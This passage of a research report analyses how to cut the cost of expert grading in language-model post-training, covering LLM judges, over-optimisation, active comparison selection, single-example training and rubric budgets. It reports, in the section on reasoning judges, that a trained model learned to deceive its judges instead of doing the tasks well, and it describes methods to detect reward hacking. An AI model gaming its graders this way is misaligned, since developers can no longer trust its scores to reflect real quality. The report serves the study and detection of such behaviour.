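In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B in place of an expert. They trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples it had graded, then trained other models against those judges without collecting any more grades from it.

Every judge that gave its score without reasoning first led to severe over-optimisation. Larger judges only delayed it, and neither rubrics nor a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented it. Rubrics did raise the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the expert from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

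A smaller judge that reasoned before scoring had an agreement of 89.3, slightly below the judge with rubrics, yet the models trained against it did get high scores from the expert. Liu and colleagues read the most successful model's answers and found that it had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing the tasks well, which a developer could not have told from the scores alone. The deception also worked on a separate benchmark with a different judge, where this 8-billion-parameter model scored about 90 percent in creative writing.

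Two judges that agree with an expert equally well before training can therefore have very different effects on the model. In the base case, spending $2.7 million on 164,000 human judgments could still produce a reward model that fails. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned reward models lasted longer with far fewer grades, probably because some of those grades were for answers the model had learned to write. But the tasks differed, and neither project had people grade the final answers.

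A developer could save expert time by detecting over-optimisation automatically. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without it. During training, this likelihood rose and fell with the stronger judges' scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. This kind of check could replace many of the grades that Ye and Benton used to decide when to stop. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases so that they could see when a model began to exploit those biases, and tried using an AI agent to find that moment in the training logs.

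### Choosing which answers to grade

Some expert judgments barely improve a reward model. If one answer to a question about the tone of a comment is "Positive" and the other is "Positive sentiment", it hardly matters which the expert prefers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that avoids such pairs. For each prompt, the model generates 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. A set of 100 small networks predicts which answer in each pair the grader would prefer, and the grader sees only the pair on which the predictions vary most.

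With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000. At 10 minutes per comparison, the cost would fall from $3.3 million to $330,000. The method also updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, whereas the standard one collected all its comparisons from the original model. The tenfold saving comes from both changes, though regular updates alone did much better than the standard method.

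Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to reach a thousandfold at a million comparisons, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data. A reward model trained on human feedback simulated the choices in place of people, and it may be more consistent than a group of experts.

Ye and Benton picked examples for the reward model's instructions at random, by how much the reward model's own scores varied, or by how far it disagreed with the expert. Neither of the last two methods made the reward model agree with the expert more than random selection did. Agreement differed more between two sets of instructions written from the same examples than between the averages for the three methods.

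Both findings can be right. Ye and Benton selected only five to ten examples at a time from a pool of about 100, and they didn't test selection for fine-tuning, where each grade changes the reward model's weights. Selecting by disagreement also doesn't save expert time, because the expert has to grade the whole pool first. Selection looks more promising for a reward model that learns from thousands of comparisons than for one that works from written instructions.

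### Training on very few questions

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single mathematics question. Its score on a 500-question test rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same as after training on 1,209 questions. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one specially designed question also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and worked better than training on larger datasets.

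Training on a single question means experts write fewer answer keys, but it doesn't reduce the number of rollouts they have to grade. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts of the question per step, and the model was still improving at step 1,540, after about 1.6 million rollouts. Grading those by hand would cost $26 million in the base case. Most of that money would pay experts to give the same grade repeatedly, since the model got almost every attempt right by step 100.

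The improvement may also have depended more on the model than on the question. Before this training, the model could already do nearly all of the working, and part of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format. Rewarding the model only for varied output, not correctness, raised its test score by 27 percentage points. A model that lacks some legal or medical skill is unlikely to learn it from one example.

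A few thousand questions may be enough to train a model that already has most of the skill. That would reduce the cost of rubrics, which depends on the number of questions. At the clinicians' pace, rubrics for 5,000 questions would cost about $150,000, compared with $6.1 million for 208,000.

### Fewer judgments, with more time for each

A developer who needs fewer judgments can spend more on each one. In the base case, $1 million buys 60,000 judgments of 10 minutes each, or 10,000 that take an hour. If larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train them may be to buy far fewer grades than developers use now and have experts take much more care over each one.

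Evidence on how far expert grading can be reduced is limited. Haiku 4.5 and the smaller Qwen3-8B each needed on the order of 100,000 grades when an expert graded every answer. Haiku 4.5 reached the same gain with a tenth of those grades and Qwen3-8B with a third, but the two models had different tasks and experts.

Careful grading is easier to justify when experts train a reward model than when they grade rollouts directly. Quick judgments can be good value in direct grading, but when a reward model learns from one grade per 21 rollouts, each mistake, including a failure to notice a flaw that hurried experts all miss, affects the scores of more rollouts.

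### How far the savings go

The table applies the main savings to R1-Zero's base-case cost of $89 million. Its figures exclude the extra time for written critiques and are valid only if savings from much smaller experiments carry over to 5.3 million rollouts.

| Method | Reduction in expert time | Orders of magnitude | Remaining bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rubric per question, at R1-Zero's rate of reuse | 14 times | 1.2 | $6.1 million |
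| One rubric per question, at ScaleRL's rate of reuse | 164 times | 2.2 | $540,000 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, full gain | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1.0 | $9 million to $30 million |
| Fine-tuned reward model, about 80% of the gain | 20 times | 1.3 | $4.4 million |
| Revised rubrics, about 35% of the gain | 30 to 50 times | 1.5 to 1.7 | $1.8 million to $3 million |
| One rubric for the whole task | 6,300 times | 3.8 | $14,000 |

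A developer can't multiply these savings together, because some of them overlap. Rubrics and reward models both replace the expert who would otherwise grade each rollout, so using both doesn't save that work twice. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving also overlaps with Ye and Benton's, because both come partly from grading the current model's answers.

A developer can combine rubrics with a smaller set of questions. Suppose it pays $150,000 for 5,000 rubrics and has a strong language model apply them to all 5.3 million rollouts. If experts also grade 100 complete answers every 50 steps, as in Ye and Benton's checks, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would need 20,800 judgments, which cost another $350,000. The total of about $500,000 in expert time fits a $1 million budget. But each rubric would have to score more than 1,000 rollouts, giving the model being trained many chances to exploit gaps in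 the rubric. The experts' checks should reveal when that happens, but repairing the rubrics would cost extra, and in Ye and Benton's experiments revised rubrics brought little further improvement.
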